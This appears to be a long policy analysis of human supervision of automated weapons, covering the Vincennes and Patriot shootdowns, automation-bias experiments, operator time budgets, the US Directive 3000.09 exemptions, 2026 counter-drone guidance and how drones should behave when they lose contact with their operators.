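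The crew was fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. It flew towards the ship and didn't answer repeated radio warnings. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reports that a crew member detected an identification code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the contact was one. The code may have come from a different aircraft near the airfield, because someone had to move the equipment's search window by hand to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

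Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he gave the order, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, when it was actually climbing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

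Aegis gave the crew the aircraft's position, height and speed, but the crew had to work out what it was. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this, but the Pentagon's report contradicts that account. In his review of the findings, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment.

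The chairman also doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive. He thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship as a threat anyway. His opinion calls for some caution, because he was defending the Navy's conduct and blamed Iran for most of what happened. But if he was right, the airliner would have been shot down even if the crew had read the data perfectly.

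Telling crews to be more sceptical of their equipment might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes needed to be more sceptical of one another and check the altitude reading again.

### Automation bias, boredom and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, as the Tornado's attackers did, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. More accurate machines may make this bias worse. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. When a system is right for months, its operators have little reason to check it and no practice at catching its mistakes.

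Long watches cause a separate problem, since even an operator who distrusts the machine may not be paying attention when it fails. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that armies shouldn't expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automated systems. Watching for something that almost never happens is tiring, and automation usually gives operators more indicators to follow and less to do.

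Operators also lose skill when they seldom do the job themselves. According to Hawley, operators who have been out of the loop are slower to detect a problem and to take the right action once they do. Over longer periods they can lose basic proficiency, as has happened to airline pilots who relied too heavily on automated flight controls. Simulators help, but it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which a person is most needed. Automation therefore tends to require more training, although armies often buy it expecting to need less.

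Hawley bases these conclusions on published human-factors research and more than 35 years of experience with air-defence systems. The conclusions fit the Patriot cases well, but he doesn't measure how quickly a crew's attention or skill declines, so they can't be used to set a maximum shift length or a minimum number of practice engagements.

### Experiments with AI advice

The largest experiment on military identification tested how readily people change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person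 could change their answer.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among those advised by AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for people with somewhat more background, where it peaked, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

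But these rates measure how much the advice swayed people, not how many mistakes they failed to catch, since someone who drops a wrong answer after good advice has used the system well.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes in May 2025, when 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed the AI when it was wrong an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to AI.

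The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%. These understate how often people deferred to the machine when it was wrong, because they are shares of a total that includes rounds with correct advice.

Its other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, is less reliable. According to the paper, this figure covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 520 rounds with advice, and the paper's total is 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

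Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers at one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. Knowledge of AI didn't significantly predict errors once the analysis accounted for which group a person was in, so lessons about AI may not explain the difference.

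The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, although in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The cadets could not have known this, and the Patriot crews were in much the same position when the Army assured them that their system was reliable.

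Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The experiment took a median of 12 minutes and didn't involve combat, so it can't show how operators perform at the end of a long watch. It also didn't test cases where the machine gives no warning.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. These findings may not carry over directly to weapons operators, who have far less time and can't run an engagement again. But they suggest that how often operators check a system, or how sure they feel, won't show whether they would catch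 a mistake.

The wider evidence is also limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks and indirect measures. No experiment cited here had trained crews monitor a realistic air-defence display for a full shift and counted how many mistaken shots they stopped.

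### Drop weak supervision, or repair it?

If operators catch so few mistakes, a commander might reasonably ask why they should stay in the process at all. The best support for this argument comes from Hawley, who writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that officials often claim human control when they have little more than "a warm body" at the console. Crews can also do harm by intervening too much during a mass missile attack, when they may be overwhelmed, so Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation in that situation.

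The Tornado case supports only part of this argument. The crew added no protection, so removing them would probably have changed nothing that night. But the software would still have labelled the Tornado a missile, and there would have been no crew to retrain afterwards. The inquiry also found that a short delay would probably have corrected the label, which suggests that a more patient crew could have saved the aircraft.

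In the F/A-18 case, removing people would also have removed the standby step, and the battery would have fired at the false track without waiting for an order. The Vincennes is the best example of people making things worse, but Aegis couldn't distinguish an airliner from a fighter, so without the crew something else would have had to make that judgement from the same ambiguous evidence.

One argument for repairing human supervision is that many of the causes of these failures were ordinary and fixable. The chairman's review of the Vincennes shootdown recommended showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and putting the vital data on the large display so that the captain didn't have to look back and forth between screens. A clear warning that a ready launcher would fire by itself might have saved the F/A-18. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024)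 draws on Army and Navy air-defence incidents, among others, and argues that training, design and procedures can all reduce automation bias.

Workload also affects whether supervisors catch mistakes. Captain Rogers was fighting small boats, directing two other warships, following a helicopter and a patrol aircraft, and dealing with a jammed gun while he tried to assess the airliner. No display would have given him much time to think. Someone with no other task might have noticed that the airliner was climbing, which is also a reason to keep the number of vehicles per operator well below the fan-out limit when the vehicles are armed.

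The Army has spent years trying some of the ways to improve human supervision of Patriot without eliminating the errors, and Hawley himself no longer knows what adequate training for this kind of supervision would look like. But the Army seems never to have tried the full remedy, which includes longer training and crews who stay in the job. It would therefore be wrong to say that the remedy has failed, though nobody has shown that it would work.

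Efforts to improve human supervision are most promising where an operator has a minute or so and some independent evidence, such as a flight plan or a second radar. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control of Patriot in this kind of crowded airspace, while accepting that heavy missile attacks needed a largely automatic design. Better training can do little for an operator who has only a few seconds and a single icon to go on.

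Operators shouldn't be removed just because they supervise poorly, but commanders shouldn't rely on them to catch mistakes. A commander who doubts that the crew could catch a mistake should judge the weapon by the software's own error rate and restrict where it may fire accordingly. The 2023 Directive doesn't require this assessment before it exempts operator-supervised defences from senior review. The exemption depends on a design that lets an operator step in, which the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also had.

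## When does an attack leave no time for a human decision?

An attack leaves no time for a human decision if the incoming weapon will arrive before anyone can judge it, or if too many weapons arrive together for the operators to judge them all. More operators can help only with the second problem. Commanders cite both problems as reasons for automatic fire.

### A time budget

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second. (The numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real system.) The missile will hit in 80 seconds. If the last useful moment to launch an interceptor is 30 seconds before impact, the crew has 50 seconds to act. An operator who needs 10 seconds to examine and approve each shot can approve five:

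(24,000 ÷ 300 − 30) ÷ 10 = 5

If six such missiles arrive together, the operator finishes with the sixth a minute after detection, which is ten seconds too late. To stop all six this way, the commander must already have given a standing authorisation, which is advance approval for every engagement that meets stated limits.

If only the speed changes, a missile travelling at 600 metres per second arrives in 40 seconds. The interceptor still needs 30 seconds, so the operator has 10 seconds before it must launch, enough for one approval instead of the five possible at half that speed. Between 600 and 800 metres per second, there is no longer time for a ten-second approval, but a launcher that fires automatically can still respond in time. Above 800, the missile is less than 30 seconds away when the radar first detects it, so automatic fire is also too late. The ship then needs earlier warning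 or a weapon that works at shorter range.

At the original speed, the commander has other ways to deal with the sixth missile. A second operator could approve five more shots, or one operator could approve all six tracks as a group. Scharre has asked whether a person who decides to engage a swarm of enemy drones needs to select each one. Group approval keeps a person in the loop, but it relies on the tracks all being alike. Commanders may have little choice but to use it against large swarms. In 2021 General Murray of Army Futures Command asked whether a person could make 100 individual decisions about which robots to engage. At ten seconds each, those decisions would take almost 17 minutes.

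The budget overstates the operator's time because it counts from detection, before the software has built a track and labelled it. If those steps take 20 seconds, the operator in the first example has time for three approvals instead of five.

A commander can also choose which decisions the operator spends those seconds on. If five of the six tracks skim the waves at missile speed and the sixth behaves more like an aircraft, a standing authorisation could cover the five and leave the operator all 50 seconds to judge the sixth. The Patriot crew had a little longer, about a minute, to judge the Tornado in 2003.

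### How crews change modes

Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot can all select and engage targets without a person firing each shot, but only "under defined conditions" (ARI, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026). On ships with Aegis, crews set many of those conditions through "doctrine statements". According to *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text written before 2000, these let operators adjust the software that runs the radar, the command functions and the weapons. A doctrine statement defines automatic actions for any target that meets specific conditions, so it works as a standing authorisation written into software. A hypothetical one might cover anything fast, low and heading for the ship within a certain distance.

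The training text calls Aegis the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare. The radar can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). An operator could not approve nearly that many in 50 seconds.

A crew needs to know the weaknesses of each mode before it writes such rules. An American specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires ship manuals to describe what the combat system can and can't do in manual, semi-automatic or automatic operation. This is partly to help crews develop their ship's doctrine.

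Who orders the change of mode is harder to establish from public sources. The clearest account is partly fictional. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper written at the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) imagines the destroyer USS Nitze sailing past Fiery Cross Reef, where China has installed anti-ship missiles. The captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission before it engages, and a key-operated "fire inhibit switch" has disabled the missile launcher. When the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds from the ship, and the interceptors launch too late to save it.

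Montgomery, a Navy commander, describes the peacetime setting as standard operating procedure. If so, the captain chooses the mode and a crew member turns the key. But the captain must still follow the rules of engagement, so a higher headquarters can limit that choice, as happened to the Patriot crews in 2003.

Montgomery argues that American policy-makers have made outdated assumptions about how much time people will have. Her story illustrates the worry but can't prove it, because she chose how much time the crew had. She also doesn't say when the radar first had a track, so nobody can work out whether automatic fire would have saved the ship. She is equally clear about the opposite risk, that an accidental launch near the reef could look to China like an attack on its sovereignty. In peacetime, taking the seconds needed for an operator's approval therefore gives some protection against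 starting a war, but a captain who already expects missiles has much less reason to wait.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, leaves even less room for a human decision. In manual mode, it identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer identifies the threat, fires and judges whether it has destroyed the target. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, says such close-in guns and missiles are built for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". The U.S. Navy says Phalanx is the only one in service that can do everything from search to kill assessment by itself.

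An operator can manually override Phalanx to make it break off from a target. This helps if the target is slow or distant. But an operator who needs ten seconds to judge a track can't use the override sensibly when a missile is three seconds away. The important decision is whether to put the gun in automatic mode, and when to take it out, for instance because a friendly helicopter is about to land.

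The US Army uses a version of the same gun on land. NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, traces it to a 2004 request from the Army's chief of staff, who wanted to better protect troops in Iraq from rockets and mortars. When its radars detect an incoming round, the system turns on strobe lights to warn people to take cover and clears the gun to fire. People on the base get a few seconds to reach shelter, which suggests that anyone approving a shot would also have only seconds.

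Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, also has "a completely autonomous defensive mode", according to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. The mode's existence doesn't show how often crews use it, who orders its use, or whether an operator can still veto a shot.

### The American exemption for local defence

American policy recognises both kinds of time pressure. Under the 2023 Directive, an operator-supervised weapon can skip senior review, the approval by top defence officials, if it engages only materiel targets in local defence against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A single missile that leaves no time for approval is an example of a time-critical attack, and the six missiles arriving together are an example of a saturation attack.

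The exemption doesn't define "time-critical" in seconds or "saturation" in number of missiles, so someone in the acquisition process has to decide whether a weapon qualifies. The 2023 version requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to ensure that officials document this decision before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as adding a box to tick, which stops weapons from going ahead without anyone asking whether they qualify. A time budget would be a sensible addition to the document, since it would show whether the weapon faces attacks that people can't handle.

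Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary acquisition process. Commanders who use them must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The restriction to materiel targets prevents a weapon from selecting people as targets, but an engagement can still kill people. Materiel means equipment, and Scharre's examples include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003 were both equipment in this sense.

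The 2023 exemption is also wider than the one in the Department of Defense's 2012 text.

| What the weapon defends | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed bases | Exempt against time-critical or saturation attacks | Same, even if the weapon stands elsewhere on a network |
| Crewed vehicles and ships | Exempt against the same attacks, for defence from on board | Same, from on board or over a network |
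| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations | Senior review | Exempt, without the time-critical or saturation condition |

Scharre reads the 2012 version as requiring the weapon to be beside the people it protected. The text used "onboard" for ships and vehicles, but only "static defense" for bases. Being close gave people physical control, because someone could walk over and shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. A crew defending a base with a launcher several kilometres away depends on the network to shut it down.

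Networks can also give people more time. If a distant radar detected the missile in the first example at 39 km instead of 24, the operator would have time for ten approvals instead of five. A base with good forward sensors may therefore have less need for automatic fire than one that relies on its own radar, although the exemption applies equally to both.

The change for uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. Scharre gives the example of a supervised weapon like Aegis on an uncrewed ship, which would have needed senior approval under the 2012 rules and no longer does. Weapons that protect sailors are exempt only if they defend against time-critical or saturation attacks, but this condition doesn't apply to weapons that protect an uncrewed ship. Scharre finds the omission interesting but doesn't explain it. It is the wrong way round if the reason for automatic fire is to save lives that would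 be lost while a human decided. A navy might reply that an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to work its defences, but the exemption still requires an operator to supervise them.

Horowitz, who led the revision, described it as "clarifications and refinements" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. That is fair for much of the document, but Scharre's description is more accurate on this point, because the revision expanded the set of weapons that can skip senior review.

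One limit did become tighter. The 2012 version required weapons to finish an engagement within the time the commander and operator intended. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and any other relevant constraints. A standing authorisation for a ship's defences should therefore set a geographic boundary as well as a time limit.

### Does the argument from speed extend to attacks?

Patriot and Aegis have fully automatic modes because a missile salvo can be too much for people to handle, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy*. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, has reported that for decades militaries used such weapons only in limited defensive roles. It described the US military as on the verge of fielding machines that could go on the offensive and pick targets without direct human input, though officials had no firm plans to hand over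 full control.

Some support for extending the argument comes from OFFSET, the DARPA programme that later ran the Fort Campbell test. In August 2020, about 40 miles south of Seattle, several dozen drones and small ground robots searched a group of buildings for beacons representing terrorists. No operator could watch them all closely, so the robots received an overall objective and used software to plan how to reach it. Some surrounded buildings while others made surveillance sweeps. Some identified beacons and chose to attack, though they carried radio transmitters instead of weapons.

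Timothy Chung, the programme manager, said the exercises explored when an operator should and shouldn't make decisions for the robots. When attacks come from several directions, he said, people may react too slowly, and "the systems can do better from not having someone intervene".

Chung knew the exercises well, but he gave no figures to support this judgement. To support it, DARPA would need to run the same mission with and without human intervention, then compare how often the robots succeeded and how often they attacked the wrong thing. Chung reported no such comparison, and the Fort Campbell workload study didn't include one either. The enemies were beacons, so the robots avoided much of the problem of telling a fighter from a civilian. Chung said the project presumed that algorithms would become reliable enough at identifying enemies, which is the main thing to establish when a commander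 is deciding whether to let armed drones attack without approval.

Besides Chung's remark, the military disadvantage of delay also supports extending the argument. A drone that waits for permission near a defended target may be destroyed before the answer comes, and a column of tanks may scatter while the operator works through a queue of requests.

An attacker usually has much more control over timing than a defender. A ship's crew can't delay an incoming missile, but a commander planning a strike can send fewer drones, or send them in waves so that their requests for approval don't arrive together. The disadvantage is that this also gives the defenders more time. Still, a commander who launches 100 drones at once, when nobody can make 100 decisions in the time available, has created much of the time pressure.

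The consequences of holding fire also differ. A ship's crew may die within a minute if the operator doesn't fire at a real missile, whereas if the operator of an attacking drone holds fire, the target usually survives for now. But waiting could be just as deadly as it is for the ship if the target is, for example, a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

Finally, defenders have better evidence about their targets. They can partly identify a missile flying at a ship by its speed, height and course, whereas an attacker has no such clues to the purpose of a parked truck. These clues can still be fatally misleading, as the Tornado shootdown showed.

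The argument from speed therefore only partly applies to attacks. It is strong when attacking drones have to defend themselves against interceptors, or when the target is about to kill people. For most other strikes, the commander can think carefully before launch, and the remaining reason for automatic fire is that it makes the attack more likely to succeed. That may be a good reason, but it is a different one, and it requires evidence that the software chooses targets well. American policy makes a similar distinction. The 2023 Directive allows autonomous weapons that attack, but however fast they are, they need senior review unless they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

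### The 2026 counter-drone guidance

In autumn 2026 the Pentagon issued new guidance on stopping drones over American bases, but the guidance did not change who may authorise automatic fire.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed a memo on the approvals that bases need before they can use counter-drone equipment. The memo is dated 28 September and became public on 2 October. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes measures to speed up radio-spectrum permissions, safety reviews and approvals for software and networks. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They must also explain any refusal in writing, and an applicant who has no answer after 30 days is to notify Hegseth's office, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). The memo does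 not change the existing rules for operational use.

A corrected copy followed, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version drops a deputy general counsel's role and sends completed legal reviews through the counter-drone task force's own legal adviser. Four days later, five federal departments announced an agreement on how to evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology without endangering aircraft (Newsroom America, *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace*, 2026). Neither the reported changes nor the agreement alters who decides to fire.

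The bigger change to commanders' powers came earlier, in guidance that Hegseth signed on 8 December 2025. It lets installation commanders act against drones beyond the fence line and judge a threat by the "totality of circumstances". Unauthorised surveillance now counts as a threat, according to the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*. The department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders flexibility, according to its *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

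The 2025 guidance gives a commander more freedom to decide that a drone is a threat, but Directive 3000.09 still governs whether software may shoot on that basis without an operator's approval. The directive's exemption for local defence covers time-critical and saturation attacks. A drone that photographs a base from outside the fence is a threat under the 2025 guidance, but it is hard to describe as either kind of attack. The exemption would therefore be a poor fit for a gun that shot down such drones automatically.

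Small drones also usually leave more time for a decision. A drone that a radar detects 2 km away, flying at 20 metres per second, takes 100 seconds to arrive, longer than the missile in the first example. A large group would be the exception, and Vincent mentions reports that some recent incursions over American bases involved coordinated swarms.

Automatic jammers can qualify for a separate exemption from senior review. In the 2023 Directive, it covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and the 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. The exemption requires neither an operator supervising the weapon nor an urgent attack. A base could therefore have an automatic jammer without senior review well before it could have an automatic gun for the same purpose, although it would still need a legal basis for jamming over American soil.

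The 2026 memo might still affect automatic fire indirectly. According to Newsroom America, an armed service that has reviewed the safety of a counter-drone weapon in a particular setup and role must not repeat the review unless a significant change adds a new danger. If a service decided that switching from operator approval to automatic fire was not such a change, a base could start using the automatic mode without a new safety review.

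## What should a weapon do when it loses contact with its operator?

A weapon that loses contact with its operator should usually stop, or at most finish a strike on a target that the operator chose very recently. The main exception is a weapon that protects people from incoming missiles, because those people may die if it stops firing.

Lost link is the state in which an uncrewed system can no longer exchange messages with its operator. In a fast attack, the operator may have too little time to decide, but lost link can prevent a decision even when there is plenty of time. Because nobody can then send the weapon new instructions, its designers and commander have to choose its response before launch.

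### How links fail

A working link can still be too slow, as with the late position reports at Fort Campbell. Suppose an armed drone warns its operator 30 seconds before it fires, and each message takes five seconds to arrive. The operator sees the warning five seconds late and must send any veto at least five seconds before the drone fires, which leaves 20 seconds to judge the shot. If messages take 15 seconds each way, the operator has no time to judge it, even though the display may look normal.

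Some links fail in only one direction. If a drone still receives commands but its video no longer reaches the operator, the operator can stop the drone but can't see whether it needs to be stopped. If only the video gets through, the operator may watch a mistaken attack without being able to prevent it. In a group of drones, a stop order may reach some and not others.

When the link fails completely, the drone's software may be unable to tell whether the cause is a jammer, a hill or a broken aerial. The operator doesn't know whether the drone has crashed or is about to strike. In a simple design, the drone treats the link as lost after a set number of seconds without a message. If the limit is ten seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres before it reacts. A much shorter limit would make it abandon missions over brief dropouts.

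False messages can be more dangerous than lost contact, because the weapon keeps operating as if its own operator were supervising it. An enemy who could imitate the operator might call off an attack or, far worse, redirect it. False navigation signals can also send a drone outside its permitted area even while its link to the operator works properly.

The 2012 Directive required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 version dropped this phrase. A Pentagon official explained that the word "control" had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from judgment. The 2023 text still protects against this risk by requiring cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms that match the harm unauthorised parties could do by interfering with the weapon.

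If the link fails, a drone that needs its operator's approval won't fire, but one that fires unless the operator vetoes the shot will still fire, because it can't distinguish a veto that never arrived from a decision to allow the shot. A weapon that relies on a veto should therefore check shortly before firing that the link works in both directions, and hold fire if the check fails.

Poor communications harm some tasks more than others. *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010) simulated a team of uncrewed vehicles that searched an area, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets. The simulation delayed messages and varied which members of the team could communicate directly. The team still searched well under poor communications, but it got worse at tracking and destroying targets as delays grew, especially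 in networks with fewer connections. Southern also tested whether the operator could compensate by revising the plan more often, and found no evidence that this helped.

The operator in these runs was a computer model based on an earlier experiment with people. The model reproduced that experiment's results, but Southern applied it to a much wider range of bad links than the experiment had covered. The study is old and describes a futuristic system, so it can't show how well today's drones work over bad links. Its main pattern is still plausible, because a target can move while a search area is fixed.

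### Return, wait, land, finish or search

Suppose a drone loses contact with its operator while flying toward a truck that the operator has marked. The drone is 25 km from its base and has enough fuel to fly 40 km.

Returning to base, the option that sounds safest, requires enough fuel, and this drone can fly only another 15 km. A drone built for a one-way trip can't go back once it has used more than half its range. Even with enough fuel, it must be able to determine its position, which may be impossible if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. Its own side must still hold the base, and the people there must recognise it, because a crew that sees an armed drone approaching without radio contact has good reason to shoot it down.

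The drone could instead circle until contact returns. This works well if it has flown behind a hill. If a jammer stays on, the drone burns fuel over hostile ground while the truck drives away. The designers also need to choose another response for when fuel runs low.

A drone that lands or disarms itself after losing contact gives up its mission to avoid a mistaken strike. This is safe only if the drone can come down somewhere harmless and the disarming mechanism works. Otherwise, it may fall on a house or leave a live warhead in a field. A successful landing behind enemy lines also gives the enemy a drone to study.

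If a drone finishes an approved strike on a truck after losing contact, a person has still chosen the target, but nobody can reverse that choice. The software has to keep tracking the same truck, and the operator's reasons for approving the strike have to remain valid. If the truck passes behind a building and another one comes out, the drone may follow the wrong vehicle. Even if it follows the right one, nobody can call off the strike if the truck stops beside a crowded bus, although the law of war may require the attacker to suspend it.

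Finally, the drone could look for other trucks. Its software would then select targets in the operator's place, and would have to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones. The enemy may have set out decoys, or may be interfering with navigation as well as the radio. If fifty drones running the same software lose contact together, they may all make the same mistake, whereas fifty operators would probably make different ones.

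Stopping may be the deadliest response for a weapon that defends people. If a launcher several kilometres from the base it protects stops firing whenever the network fails, an enemy can cut the network and then hit the base. But if the launcher keeps firing automatically, nobody at the base can stop it from shooting down a friendly aircraft. A small crew beside the launcher could take over supervision, which is an advantage of the older American arrangement that kept people close to such weapons.

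A weapon may combine several responses. It might circle for two minutes, then try to return, and disarm itself if it can't reach the base. The commander needs to know the whole sequence, because the weapon will reach the last step if the jamming continues.

### How an approval goes stale

An operator approves a strike based on the most recent sighting of the target. The longer the drone goes without seeing the target, the less that approval justifies the strike.

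A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, or 36 km per hour, can be 1.8 km away after three minutes. If it can drive in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 10 square km:

π × (10 × 180)² ≈ 10.2 million square metres

The area grows with the square of the time, so doubling the time quadruples the area.

| Time since the last sighting | Greatest distance travelled | Area the vehicle could be in |
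|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 300 m | 0.3 square km |
| 1 minute | 600 m | 1.1 square km |
| 3 minutes | 1.8 km | 10 square km |
| 10 minutes | 6 km | 113 square km |
| 20 minutes | 12 km | 452 square km |

The last row applies to the tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes before the swarm set out. At this speed, a single tank could be anywhere in an area larger than many cities.

Roads and rivers narrow the search. A truck that keeps to one road must be somewhere on a 3.6 km stretch after three minutes, counting both directions, though many other trucks may be using the same road. If two others of the same model are within reach, all three are equally easy to find, and the drone attacks the first one it finds, it hits the truck the operator chose only a third of the time.

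A target's possible movement should be counted from the last sighting, which may have been well before the link failed. If a scout's report was five minutes old when the operator approved the strike, and the drone then flies for three minutes without seeing the truck, the truck may be 4.8 km from where the scout saw it. It could be anywhere in an area of about 72 square km, seven times what the operator would estimate by counting only the three minutes of flight.

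A drone whose camera stays on the truck avoids this problem, even without a link. But the approval can become outdated in other ways. Civilians may climb into the truck, friendly troops may capture it, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. Good software might detect the civilians, but it couldn't detect a ceasefire.

An approval should therefore expire after a time that depends on the target. If the drone's camera covers 300 metres in every direction from the truck's last known position, the truck could leave that area in 30 seconds, so the approval should last no longer than that once the drone has lost sight of it. Approval to attack a fuel depot can last longer because the depot doesn't move, though people may still arrive after the operator last saw it.

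### The 2012 rule on lost communications

For just over ten years, American policy had a specific rule about lost links. The Department of Defense's original 2012 Directive required that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator hadn't previously selected. The Department's 2017 amendment left the rule unchanged and updated only organisational titles and references.

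The rule still let a drone finish a strike on a target that an operator had selected, and it didn't specify how recent the selection had to be. The Directive's general requirement to finish engagements within the time the commander and operator intended still applied. A weapon that didn't comply with the rule could go to senior review, so the rule wasn't an absolute ban.

The sentence is missing from the Department of Defense's official 2023 text. Neither Scharre, in his notes on the most significant changes, nor Human Rights Watch, in its comparison, mentions the removal. The new version instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The drafters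 may have thought this made the old sentence unnecessary.

For an attack drone, the two versions usually lead to the same result. Under both, the drone doesn't need senior review if it only finishes a strike on the truck its operator selected, but it does if it goes on to hunt for other trucks.

A drone meant to stay with one truck might, because of a design flaw, sometimes switch to another when the signal drops. The Pentagon's 2012 rule specifically required designers to prevent this fault. The 2023 version covers it only through general requirements. Designers must minimise failures, which are defined to include communications degradation, jamming and spoofing (false signals). Under the same definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Testing also has to provide only "sufficient confidence", whereas the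 2012 version required the Pentagon to "ensure" the result. Scharre calls the newer wording a softer requirement.

An automatic defensive gun on an uncrewed ship could also lose contact with its operators. The Directive's 2023 exemption from senior review covers such guns only if they are operator-supervised and designed to let operators end an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Because degraded communications can cause a failure, a strict reader could argue that a gun that keeps firing after its only link has failed isn't operator-supervised and needs senior review. The Directive doesn't address this explicitly, and a navy could reply that the gun was designed for supervision and that the failure was temporary.

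The 2023 rules on testing fill part of the gap. After initial operational testing, testers must look for new "operating states" whenever the software changes, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each one. A new response to a lost link would probably count as an operating state. The director could therefore order tests of an update that gave a fielded drone a new way to search for targets during jamming, but only if testers recognised the change.

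The old sentence would still be worth restoring in the update that the White House ordered in June 2026. It gave engineers a plain instruction for a failure that is common in war. Now they have to work one out from a definition, an exemption and several general requirements. A restored rule could also improve on the original by limiting how long an operator's target selection remains valid.

### Jamming in Ukraine

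CSIS writes that most uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts their connection to the operator. It estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, so each side has a strong incentive to jam the other's drones and to make its own less dependent on radio. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and they probably don't all respond to a lost connection in the same way.

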